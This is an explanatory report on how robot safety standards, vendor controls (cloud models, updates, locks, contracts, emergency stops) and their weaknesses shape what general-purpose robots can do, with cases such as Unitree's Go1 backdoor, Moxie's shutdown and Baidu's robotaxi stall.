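These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 10218 also excludes consumer products and robots that serve the public, so it doesn't apply to the performances and exhibitions where many of today's humanoids are used. Humanoids have kicked children at such shows in China. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

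### What the EU's machinery law requires

The EU's binding Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers both household and industrial machines. 1X plans to sell NEO outside the US from 2027, so robots it places on the European market once the regulation applies will have to comply.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer must assess the hazards of a machine's intended use and of foreseeable misuse. If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must cover how the manufacturer can expect that behaviour to develop after the sale. The control system must also keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement space". Defining that task and space comes close to the written declaration that effectively narrow robots usually lack. But the regulation doesn't set how narrow the task has to be, and a manufacturer could try to define it as household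 chores. The manufacturer would then have to assess more hazards than under a narrower definition.

The strictest procedure, an examination by an independent body, applies when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the arm. A model that only decides how to fold a shirt doesn't require this examination if a conventional system stops the arm. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and it is debatable whether the term covers a model that stays fixed between updates, as most VLAs in service probably do.

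| Rule | Status | What an assessment covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | New edition in 2025 | The robot, before anyone gives it a job |
| ISO 10218-2 | New edition in 2025 | The application, usually one set of tasks in one installation |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | The robot, including how it balances and stops |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The machine, for the use its manufacturer declares |

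None of these rules approves a robot for everything its model can do. Under ISO 10218-2, a new task with new hazards needs a new assessment even if the robot stays in the same place. Under the EU regulation, a manufacturer can sell the same machine to any number of sites, but someone who later changes it, even purely digitally, may have to take on the manufacturer's duties. This applies if the manufacturer hadn't planned for the change and it creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for further protection. A vendor that included future skills in its original assessment could therefore add them by update without starting the assessment again.

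In the US, industrial robots need no comparable approval before sale. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and the national robot standard follows ISO 10218.

### The cost of a second job

Kelkar's estimate that the machine accounts for only $20 of every $100 spent on deployment helps to explain why a buyer may leave a flexible robot in one job. Suppose a first job costs $100 in total, and a share *s* of the $80 for installation and safety carries over to a second. Giving the same robot the second job then costs

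$$80\,(1-s),$$

compared with $100 for a separate machine. If nothing carries over, the buyer saves only 20 per cent, and the two jobs have to take turns. If three-quarters carries over, the second job costs $20. The savings from a generalist thus depend much more on reusing the workplace than on reusing the robot.

Some robot builders doubt that factories want flexibility. Jacobs reports that Max Goncharov, chief technology officer of RemBrain, told a conference that in factories "efficiency means more specialized robots". Nicolaus Radford's company Persona AI is developing a humanoid for a single trade, shipyard welding, where the work is dangerous and employers struggle to recruit. In both cases the reason for specializing is commercial, and it would remain even if the robots could do many tasks.

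Kelkar's $80 isn't fixed, however, even without the savings lighter robots might bring. AIR replaces some of the preparation with labour, since an operator controls it from the first shift while it records the work. Embodied AI's press release says AIR typically learns the job within a month. If this holds in practice, the buyer gets useful work from the start of each new job instead of paying for a long project first.

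### Whether the barrier is moving

Factories and warehouses appear to be a growing market for humanoids. By IDC's figures, less than 15 per cent of the robots deployed in 2025, or fewer than about 2,700, went to uses other than performances, education, data collection and tours. Counterpoint's shares imply about 4,000 for factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 alone. The two firms define their categories differently, but the difference is so large that definitions probably do not explain all of it. Some of the new robots may be in pilots that end as the one at Spartanburg did. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake entertainment and research as the main sources of demand within five years.

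Deploying robots at more sites doesn't necessarily give each robot more tasks. IDC found that over 80 per cent of users plan to deploy robots within three years for jobs such as stacking pallets, picking goods and loading machines. A company could install thousands of humanoids for this work and give each a single station. Humanoids would then no longer be confined to stages and laboratories, but they would remain about as narrow as before.

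The workplace fairly reliably keeps a robot from moving into new work unnoticed, because someone has to pay for the change and, in a factory, assess it. It does much less to stop a company that wants to expand its robots' work, since each completed assessment and reusable installation makes the next job cheaper. If BMW's Leipzig plant can reuse most of the safety work from battery assembly when AEON moves to exterior parts, one of the main reasons for keeping a robot at a single station will be much weaker.

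## How vendors control robots after delivery

A factory usually has to pay for new installation work before a robot can take on a second job, but the vendor can remotely change what the robot does. Vendors keep this control through the computers that run the model, software updates and contracts. Most of these controls need a network connection, so their value as safeguards depends partly on what happens when the connection fails.

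| Means of control | Where it acts | Who holds it | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted inference | The remote computers that run the model | The model's developer | The robot receives no new movements |
| Over-the-air update | The robot's software | The vendor, sometimes with the owner's consent | The old version keeps running |
| Feature or movement lock | The robot's software | The vendor | The lock stays on |
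| No-go zone | The robot's navigation software | The owner, through the vendor's app | The zone still works if the robot stores it |
| Remote supervision | Cameras and remote controls | The vendor's staff | The helper can't see or act |
| Usage terms | The contract | The vendor | The terms still apply, but the vendor may not learn of a breach |
| Account suspension | The vendor's servers | The vendor | Functions that don't need the account may continue |
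| Remote disable command | The robot's software | The vendor | The command doesn't arrive |
| Emergency stop on the machine | The motors or their safety controller | Anyone within reach | The button still works |

### A model in a data centre

Physical Intelligence opened the Pi API as a beta on 13 October 2026. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software use another's. This one gives the vendor the most direct control, because the robot has no model of its own. The customer's robot sends camera images and other sensor data to a gateway, and a model in a data centre sends back the next movements. Nakamura (2026), in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, explains that customers who used the company's earlier, published models had to provide their own computers. With the API, customers send in their recordings, and the fine-tuning and the finished model both stay on computers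 that Physical Intelligence manages.

*The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Quan Vang as saying that "almost all" of the company's own robot evaluations use a model in a data centre. According to Understanding Robots, most of the customer applications in the API announcement, in places as far apart as Japan and Switzerland, also ran from the cloud.

Distance adds little delay when the network is good. PulseAugur's *Physical Intelligence uses Modal for real-time robot control* reports that the network adds 10 to 15 milliseconds. The connection uses UDP, a protocol that doesn't delay new messages to resend lost ones. π0.7's computing time brings the total delay to roughly 50 to 140 milliseconds, well within what its developers trained it to handle.

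If the connection drops, a robot running π0.7 usually has at most about one second of planned movement left, the length of an action chunk. After that, the robot's own controller has to hold the arms still, lower them or switch off the motors. The robot's builder has to prepare this response in advance because the data centre can no longer send commands. Nakamura notes that customers still have to connect the machine, test it on site and deal with failures themselves.

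Physical Intelligence can turn down an applicant, stop serving a customer or replace a model that many robots use. These powers are better suited to controlling who uses its models than which tasks the robots do. A model fine-tuned to fold towels and one fine-tuned to cut vegetables would go through the same gateway, and the company wants its models to do both. It holds each customer's recordings, so it could compare them with the job the customer described, but someone would have to decide which jobs to refuse.

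### A model on the robot

Google DeepMind offers a model that works without the cloud. Its first version took 250 milliseconds to go from seeing to acting, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*. That may be slower than π0.7 over a good connection, though the two figures may not cover the same steps. But a local model's delay doesn't vary with the network. Sunday Robotics moved its humanoid's software from cloud servers onto the robot because fluctuations in home Wi-Fi were harming its performance, Understanding Robots reports.

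In July, Google DeepMind announced a second version of its on-device model, for the many robots that must work without an internet connection. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) claims the model can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples. A robot therefore doesn't need the cloud to be general, although a larger remote model may still be more capable.

Figure also runs Helix on the robot. The fastest part of a humanoid's control almost has to run there. Helix 02, for example, adjusts balance and contact 1,000 times a second, so a 10-millisecond trip over a network would take as long as ten adjustments. A vendor could still run the slower layers, which interpret instructions, in a data centre.

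When the model runs on the robot itself, a vendor can no longer stop the robot simply by ceasing to send movement commands. Maginative's *Google Announces On-Device Gemini Robotics Model* reports that Google at first restricted access to its local model through a programme for "trusted testers". This limits who receives a copy but does little to control what a robot does with it afterwards. Figure has more control because it plans to sell the robot and the model together, so it can build locks and updates into both.

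### Updates that an owner can or can't refuse

Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* show how a vendor can keep control of software that runs on a customer's equipment. Intrinsic supplies an operating system for robots, and each machine must contact the company's servers at least once a month. If it doesn't, Intrinsic may suspend the software, or the software may stop working. The company can't send a disable command to an offline robot, but it can let the robot's permission run out. But a long network fault could also stop a robot that was working properly.

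Intrinsic also requires customers to install critical updates within 15 days. If a customer does not, the company can suspend access or install the update itself. Critical updates include those that address a risk of injury, a security flaw or serious crashes, and any others Intrinsic designates as critical. Customers who pass the software on must write the same powers into their own contracts, so Intrinsic's control extends to factories with which it has no agreement.

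Vendors of home robots have used similar terms for years. Owners who accept Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* consent to automatic updates. Boston Dynamics reserves the right to update the subscription-based cloud version of Orbit to fix a severe bug or vulnerability (*Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale*, 2024).

The Chinese robot maker EngineAI (2026) keeps much less control. Its control app connects to the robot by local radio, and the current version has no internet remote control, cloud service or user accounts. Owners may skip updates, although some functions may then stop working properly. The robots can perform martial-arts moves, which the company calls high-risk. If one of those moves proved more dangerous than expected, EngineAI could publish a fix but would apparently have to rely on owners to install it.

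### Locks, zones and remote helpers

A feature lock removes an ability. For example, 1X blocks its robot NEO from cooking. A movement lock restricts speed, force or the range of a joint. Both locks are part of the robot's software and keep working offline, so they are more dependable than a command from headquarters. Vendors also sell exceptions, such as Boston Dynamics' research licence for programming its four-legged robot Spot joint by joint. Buyers must acknowledge that the robot may then behave unexpectedly.

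No-go zones restrict where a robot goes. NEO's owner sets them in an app, and 1X's remote operators must also respect them, according to Particle's *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*. A zone is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is off by half a metre, the robot can enter a forbidden room before its software registers that it has crossed the doorway. Zones also do little to restrict tasks, since a robot allowed in the kitchen can reach everything on the counter.

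According to *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, 1X supervises NEO remotely only during sessions that the owner has approved and can end at any time, and the robot otherwise runs locally by default. These rules protect the family's privacy, but they mean that a remote expert is usually not watching when the robot makes a mistake. A vendor that watched continuously could step in sooner, but it would need a permanent camera feed from the home.

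### What the contracts allow

The clearest right to disable a robot is in Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), in the version of December 2025. The buyer owns the machine but only licenses its software. The licence ends immediately, and Boston Dynamics may switch off some or all of the robot's functions, if the buyer:

- intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, or as a weapon;
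- uses it, or tries to, for an illegal or extremely hazardous purpose;
- uses it in a home or other consumer setting in an unstructured way;
- bought it at an academic discount and uses it for other work.

The first three conditions are plausible safety rules, while the last protects a price. The contract allows the same response to all four, so a customer who knows that a robot can be locked remotely still can't tell whether the lock is meant to protect people.

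Boston Dynamics also has to find out about the misuse. It may collect data from the robot to answer support requests and improve its products, but the clause on logs doesn't mention looking for forbidden uses. The clause on disabling robots allows the company to act but doesn't require it to, so someone intimidated by a customer's Spot couldn't rely on that clause to make the company act.

Before delivery, the terms require US police forces and other public safety buyers to adopt a policy for using Spot, make the policy's provisions public and take a basic safety course. These conditions restrict the people around the robot and don't depend on a connection to it.

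Unitree asks buyers of its robot dogs to promise not to use them for military purposes that endanger national security. Customers under sanctions may be unable to register a robot or use its functions, and the company may adjust features to comply with local law, but it doesn't describe how it would impose these restrictions or make these adjustments. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* does put financial pressure on owners. Unauthorised modification voids the warranty, and the free warranty doesn't cover damage that an owner's program causes in developer mode. Owners willing to pay for repairs can ignore that pressure.

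1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid resale. Customers see the full terms of sale only at purchase, so someone who has paid a deposit may not yet know what powers 1X will keep over the robot. They can still cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites them to order. Figure and Tesla don't appear to have published sale terms for their humanoids, so it is unclear what rights they would have over a customer's robot.

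Account clauses can be much broader than Spot's list of forbidden uses. The drone maker DJI may end a user's access to its developer service without notice and for any reason. UBTECH's *Terms of use* (2018) allow the company to freeze or permanently disable an account after clear, serious or repeated violations. The effect of a suspension depends on the robot's design. A robot using the Pi API would lose access to its model, but one that needs an account only for scheduling could keep working.

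### Three kinds of stop

A "kill switch" can mean a button on the robot, an automatic response to a lost signal, or a command from the vendor. Each protects against a different danger, so a robot that has one may still need the others.

The emergency stop is for a person who can see what is going wrong. It should work without the vendor, the network or the AI model. Doosan Robotics' *Emergency Stop*, from a manual for robot arms, tells users to treat the button as a complementary measure, not a safeguard. This is because somebody has to notice the danger, reach the button and press it in time, while a fence protects people even if nobody notices the danger.

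Emergency stops also differ in what they do to the motors. Doosan's arms use Safe Stop 1 by default, which brings the motors to a controlled halt before cutting their power. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a mobile robot whose wheels hold their position after it stops, so it doesn't slide down a slope. MiR's *Types of stop* distinguishes a mobile warehouse robot's emergency stop from its protective stop, which the safety system triggers by itself and which can end automatically after two seconds.

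At Robot House, a research home at the University of Hertfordshire, a robot halts automatically if its wireless emergency stop becomes disconnected, according to Robot House's *Releasing the emergency stop*. Without this rule, a person could not stop the robot with the remote control if its battery were flat. When restarted, the robot may still have its old destination stored and immediately set off for it, so Robot House tells users to clear the area first.

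Losing the connection to a wireless button is different from losing the connection to the cloud. A robot with an onboard model can safely keep working without the internet, and stopping it whenever the Wi-Fi failed would make it less useful without making it much safer. If the model runs in the cloud, the robot has to stop within about a second of losing its connection, and its designer has to choose a posture it can hold while stopped.

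A remote disable command is for dangers that people on site can't or won't stop. The owner might be using the robot to threaten someone, or the vendor might have discovered a fault that hasn't yet appeared at that site. The command is far too slow to help someone whose hand is caught in a gripper. If a vendor employee took ten seconds to notice a problem and send the command, NEO could walk 14 metres in that time.

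### When a stop makes a robot fall

Because a legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, its emergency stop can be a hazard. PAL Robotics' two-legged research robot, Kangaroo, has one stop button on its body and another on a remote control. The company's *Emergency Halt Procedure* warns that pressing either makes the robot's legs go limp, so it collapses. Users must first attach the robot to a crane or other support and then stay clear, which is practical in a laboratory but not in a hallway.

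Some makers provide a gentler way to stop the robot. On a humanoid from Fourier, a "Stand" button pauses the robot while its motors keep it upright, and a separate emergency stop is for abnormal movement and electrical faults (Fourier's *After Operation Completion*). The "Stand" button works only while the balance software and motors do. If either one causes the problem, the user has to let the robot fall. The user has very little time to judge which fault has occurred, and pressing the wrong button could injure someone.

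Too many emergency stops can also add to the danger. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, for a legged robot, advises against using the button for everyday stops because the robot loses its controlled stability each time. Wheels reduce this problem, but Avular's *Emergency stop controller* warns that the company's robot brakes so sharply when it loses power that a tall load could tip it over.

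These hazards matter more for a remote command, because the sender may not know what the robot is carrying or who is next to it. A vendor should therefore usually have the robot put down its load, move to a stable posture and refuse further work. Cutting the motors at once makes sense only if moving is more dangerous than falling. A robot on the stairs with a child below it might not be able to carry out either command safely.

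### One fault across a fleet

The best argument for vendor control is that a vendor can see a pattern no single owner would notice. The packing robot, for example, causes a harmful failure about once every 83 shifts. One owner might blame bad luck, but a vendor with 1,000 of these robots would receive about 12 reports per shift.

Suppose a new version of the model is the cause. If each owner had one robot and withdrew the new version only after a harmful failure on their own site, there would eventually be 1,000 such failures. If the vendor recognised the pattern after one shift and withdrew the version everywhere, there would be about 12. If every owner waited the full 15 days that Intrinsic allows for a critical update, there would be about 180 at one shift a day. The failure rate and fleet size are invented, but the comparison shows why it matters how quickly a model is withdrawn, as well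 as who has the right to withdraw it.

Developers can withdraw a faulty model fastest when it runs in the cloud, because they can replace the shared model once for every connected robot. With onboard models, each robot has to download the previous version and restart, and offline robots keep the faulty one. But a central system can also spread a fault to every robot on the same day. A vendor can reduce this risk by trying a new model on a few robots first. With ten robots, it would expect only one harmful failure in about eight shifts, so a short trial would catch common faults but miss rare ones.

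Waymo showed fleet control in practice, though with cars, when it paused its service during the San Francisco power cut and later updated every car. The pause worked partly because each car could find a place to stop, and because Waymo owned the cars and had somewhere to put them.

A vendor of household robots would have a harder task because it couldn't send employees to collect thousands of machines from private homes in one evening. Each robot would have to reach a safe position by itself and stay there. No vendor of generalist robots appears to have publicly reported a fleet-wide recall, rollback or shutdown. The contracts are good evidence that some vendors have the right to intervene, but weak evidence that they could do it quickly and safely.

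Rolling back a model can cause problems for owners too. If they had given their robots tasks that only the latest version could do, the older version would fail at them, perhaps dangerously. The vendor would then have to block those tasks as well, and a robot that did five jobs before the rollback might do only two after it. Owners who depended on the other three would press the vendor to restore them, possibly before it had found the fault that led to the rollback.

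## What weakens a vendor's control

A vendor can limit a robot to a few tasks only while the vendor wants to, stays in business, makes software the owner needs and keeps anyone else from using its access to the robot. Each of these conditions has already failed somewhere, although several of the cases involve drones, taxis or a children's robot, because few customers have had a generalist robot for long. Even when all four conditions hold, one faulty update or hostile order can reach every robot the vendor controls.

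### Vendors can lift their own limits

Vendors usually have a commercial reason to let a robot do more, and they can remove their own restrictions with an update. 1X, for example, is only temporarily blocking NEO from cooking. It plans to charge $499 a month for the robot, and each new chore would give subscribers another reason to keep paying.

The drone maker DJI has loosened a safety limit that it set itself. In 2013 it began programming its drones to stay out of restricted airspace around airports, although no law required it to. It added more zones after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). DJI (2025) announced an update that turned the US no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" from 13 January 2025. Pilots who install the update see a warning in the app but can keep flying. DJI had already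 made this change in several European countries, and it began extending it to the rest of the world in November 2025.

One practical reason DJI gave was that US pilots could get official approval to fly near an airport immediately but then had to wait for DJI to review a separate request, which delayed businesses and emergency services. The company also argued that regulators hold pilots responsible, had never required its zones, and had seen no evidence of increased risk in Europe. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that there was "substantial evidence" that the zones had contributed significantly to safety.

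A DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles that same month, a few days before the US update, so the update can't have caused it. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that the pilot was sentenced to 14 days in prison and fined $156,000. The case somewhat supports DJI's view that the law can deal with reckless pilots, though only after they have caused damage.

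A defender of vendor control could point out that DJI gave up its lock only once other protections existed, such as official airspace maps and a radio signal that identifies most drones in flight. The change was also public and debated, which wouldn't happen if a robot just became less clumsy. But DJI went ahead anyway, and household robots have no equivalent of the aviation authority to provide other protections.

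Robot vendors may have more reason than DJI to be cautious. DJI could return responsibility to the pilot, but a robot that cooks by itself has no pilot. If it starts a fire, the owner will probably blame the vendor.

### Other people can use the vendor's access

In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dog without telling buyers. Anyone who found the service could see where the dogs were and watch live video from those that were online, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. In some cases an intruder could also have taken full control of a dog. Dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been exposed at some point.

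The researchers couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to spy on its customers or had just written its software carelessly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, called it an intentional breach of national security, which goes further than the researchers' evidence.

Unitree said that hackers had obtained a management key for another company's cloud service, and that it had shut the service down. It said its newer robots, including its humanoids, had a more secure version and weren't affected. It also said such services were common in robots. If so, other makers' customers may have the same problem.

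Researchers have also reported taking over networked humanoids and gaining the kind of access that would let an intruder unlock restricted movements, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026).

A takeover can weaken confinement by bypassing the robot's model. A robot that folds towels badly is narrow while its model controls it, but an intruder who can teleoperate it supplies the skill the model lacks. Only the body and any limits the intruder can't change still restrict the robot. NEO's motors, for example, can drive it at more than four times its walking speed.

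An intruder may be able to spy through a robot without controlling its movement. The Hacker News describes a researcher who could access the camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots in early 2026. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says as many as 7,000 robots were exposed.

Remote access also helps vendors repair security flaws. Unitree could close the Go1 service for every customer because the service ran through a central system, whereas owners of a robot with no connection would have to install a fix themselves. A vendor can also limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each robot its own, so that a thief can access only one robot. But good security only ensures that no one except the vendor decides what the robot may do, and the vendor may still loosen the limits.

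### Owners can run robots without the vendor

Physical Intelligence has published the weights (the numbers produced by training) of π0 and π0.5. Anyone with a suitable computer can run and fine-tune these models without asking the company. If the company discovered that π0.5 behaved dangerously near children, it could warn people but couldn't withdraw the copies. It could, however, replace the model for every customer using the Pi API.

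People already use open models for serious work. The Siemens team at Erlangen started from the open model π0.5 to teach its robot arms to pack bags. RoboDojo's release rule for verified results also adds to the supply of open models.

These models aren't yet good enough to let many robots do more than narrow work. π0.5 failed most of RoboDojo's real-robot tests, and probably failed on nearly half of Siemens's bags even after fine-tuning. An owner who escapes the vendor's control therefore still has an unreliable robot. However, Physical Intelligence announced π0.5 only a year before π0.7. If open models stay about a year behind private ones, a vendor that forbids a task will delay determined owners by about that long.

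An owner also needs access to the robot's body. A better open model would not have helped Timothy B. Lee, whose Unitree dog was locked, and someone who buys a locked humanoid would have to break the lock before using an open model with it. Industrial arms such as those at Erlangen, however, accept commands from outside software. Open models thus weaken the model developer's control much more than the robot maker's.

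The EU's new machinery rules may deter companies from making such changes, since they could take on the manufacturer's duties by doing so. Hobbyists are less likely to know or care about this. Only a few owners need the skill to fine-tune a model, because they can share the result with everyone who has the same robot.

### When the vendor closes or changes hands

In December 2024 Embodied (not the Swiss Embodied AI), the maker of the children's companion robot Moxie, told customers that it was shutting down. It expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days (Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024)), because the robots depended on its servers.

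Former Embodied engineers then worked on OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run a Moxie from their own computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update before the servers closed. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* gives the date as 30 January 2025 and confirms that OpenMoxie requires the update, so owners who missed it were left with a robot that didn't work. Owners who installed both the update and OpenMoxie had a robot that no vendor controlled.

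The outcome for a generalist robot would depend on where its model runs:

| How the robot runs | If the vendor closes |
|---|---|
| Model on the vendor's servers | The robot stops, unless the owner can connect it to another server |
| Onboard software that needs regular permission from the vendor | The robot may stop when the permission runs out |
| Onboard software that needs no permission | The robot keeps working, but without security fixes or recalls |

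At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* (2026). One of them, Dataa Robotics, had presented itself as the world's first cloud-based robot operator. Another, Infore Robotics, was valued at $500 million ten months after its founding and entered liquidation in July 2026. An investor told Yicai that another wave of closures could follow.

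Control can also pass to a new owner. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and proposed transferring ownership to its main Chinese supplier (Bloomberg Law, *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private*, 2025). Whoever buys a robot company would normally get its update system too, and customers who trusted the old management have no say in what the new management permits.

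Protecting customers against a vendor's failure also makes the vendor's restrictions easier to escape. A robot that depends on its vendor's cloud stops working if the vendor closes, so a factory might insist on a copy of the model that it can run itself, much as Moxie's owners got OpenMoxie. With that copy, the factory could also keep using the robot for a task that the vendor had decided was unsafe.

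### One fault or order for a whole fleet

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, where more than 1,000 were in service. Police blamed a "system failure" (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic and called the police. China suspended robotaxi permits for several months and restored them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

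Central control changes the pattern of failures even if it doesn't change the average. Suppose that each of 1,000 robots has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious software fault on any day, so that one robot fails per day on average. If the faults are independent, more than five robots will fail on the same day only about once in four and a half years. If they all share one system and every fault affects the whole fleet, all 1,000 will fail together about once in three years, with no failures in between.

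The shared fleet would also look safer than it is. The chance that it runs for two years without a fault is

$$0.999^{730} \approx 0.48,$$

so nearly half of such fleets would have a perfect record after two years. The independent robots would have had about 730 failures between them, and the vendor would have had plenty of practice at dealing with them.

A hostile command could reach as many robots as a fault could. Someone who stole the vendor's credentials, or a government with power over the vendor, could send one command to every connected robot. Even a command to stop would be harmful if it made walking humanoids fall. No such attack on a fleet of generalist robots appears to be publicly known.

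Central control can also impose a limit quickly. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had driven into work zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). The regulator had to deal with only one company. If thousands of private owners had controlled the cars, the restriction would have taken much longer to impose, and some owners would have ignored it.

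Waymo's response is probably the best evidence that vendor control can confine a whole fleet, but a regulator had to order it. A robot vendor can keep much of this advantage and reduce the risk by staggering its updates and building in limits that no remote command can change, such as weak motors.

### The US ban on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which authorises wireless and other electronic equipment, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, so they cannot be imported or sold in the US. The ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and, according to National Law Review, robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. It can also affect US companies that build their robots abroad, because it applies based on where a robot is produced.

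The government's stated reasons for the ban include that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The determination behind the ban cites the Go1 case as evidence and also warns that relying on foreign robots makes the supply chain vulnerable.

Commercial rivalry may have played a part. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint, told Liu that the timing was probably no accident, since several Chinese makers were preparing to go public, and that US robot makers would benefit greatly. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing national security to suppress Chinese companies. The security flaws are real either way, but domestically made robots can have them too.

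The ban leaves most of the existing risk in place. Companies can still import and sell robots that the FCC has already authorised, and owners can keep the ones they have. Universities such as Harvard and MIT bought Unitree robots through the distributor RoboStore, which now plans to make its own robots on Long Island (Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026)). Fixed industrial arms are exempt, so a factory can still install a new foreign-made arm and run it on an AI model in a data centre.

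Existing robots also need updates to stay secure. Until at least 1 January 2029, an FCC waiver allows updates that fix security flaws and keep the robots compatible with other systems. If the waiver ended while the robots were still in use, the ban could make them easier to take over. It is less clear how the waiver would apply to an update that taught a robot new tasks.

The ban limits which companies can gain remote control of robots in the US, but not what any robot may do. A US-made humanoid with a badly protected update system could still enter the market.

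### China's planned identity codes

China is also tightening its rules. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry announced a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, one of nine mandatory standards it wants. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) explains that each robot would carry a unique, unalterable identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on, and could not encourage emotional dependence.

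*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) makes clear that the ministry was seeking comments on the plan to write the standard, not on a finished text. The ministry allows 18 months to develop each standard, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), so the ethics standard may not be ready until the middle of 2028. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot are helping to draft it. They know the technology well, but they have an interest in rules that are cheap to follow.

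A registered identifier for each robot would help most when a vendor has closed or a robot has changed hands. Officials who learned of a dangerous fault could still look for the affected machines, provided that somebody kept the register up to date. An identifier would help less if an intruder took control of a robot, since it would identify the robot but not the person controlling it. It would also stay the same if an owner installed an open model, so investigators would need a separate record of the robot's software.

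DJI made a similar trade when it replaced its no-fly zones with warnings and relied on the authorities to trace reckless pilots. Tracing can deter an owner who fears punishment, but it doesn't physically prevent misuse. Two of China's other planned standards may come closer to physical prevention because they cover mechanical safety and the management of the whole machine.

China is restricting exports too. From 29 December, exporters need licences for certain legged robots and for some joints, software and technology, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The government cites possible military uses, such as reconnaissance. Together with US import restrictions, these controls may make more robots in each country depend on domestic vendors. That would reduce the danger of a foreign government commandeering the robots, but domestic vendors could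 still use an update to widen the range of work the robots do.

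## Whether general-purpose AI models can supply what robots lack

The range of jobs a robot does may also come to depend on a company that neither built the robot nor trained a model for it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that works with text, images and code. The Economist writes in the article carried by Hindustan Times that OpenAI didn't design Astra to interact with the physical world, but that the model can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm.

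The test behind that claim was small. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap arm, a set of brushes and a reference picture, and the painting was very good after five iterations. Simonian posted the result on Twitter, so the evidence is a demonstration by an employee of the developer, with no success rate. Painting also suits Astra because the canvas stays still during the model's pauses between movements, which last seconds.

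Most robots need hours of demonstrations to learn a new job. A general model that could reliably work out an unfamiliar task by itself would remove much of that need, but it couldn't improve the robot's hands.

### Dividing the work

In April 2022, Google researchers combined an LLM with a robot in a system called SayCan. To clean up a spill, the LLM would list steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Its general knowledge helped it choose suitable objects, such as a rag rather than a placemat. The system then scored which steps the robot could perform, and the robot carried them out using skills Google had already trained. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) gives SayCan's planning accuracy as 84 per cent.

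In another early system, Code as Policies, the LLM wrote a program that combined ready-made movements, but engineers had to build an interface by hand for each robot. Inner Monologue added progress checks, with a vision-language model describing the scene so that the LLM could change its plan after a failure.

Developers keep the planner separate because larger models respond more slowly. The largest version of RT-2, Google's first VLA, had 55 billion parameters and ran on four chips outside the robot. It was the most capable version but could issue only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and produces one second of movement in 73 milliseconds. Astra probably has trillions of parameters, so it stores far more knowledge than π0 but responds much more slowly.

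In *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, Boston Dynamics describes how its developers built a layer connecting one of Google's Gemini Robotics models to the programming interface of Spot, its four-legged robot. They told the model in ordinary language that it had a mobile robot with cameras and an arm, instead of programming every step of the task. Google has also moved some of the reasoning into the model that controls the robot. The vision-language-action (VLA) model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) can reason explicitly about its actions, and it controls three different robots without extra training for each.

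### When a general model moves the arm itself

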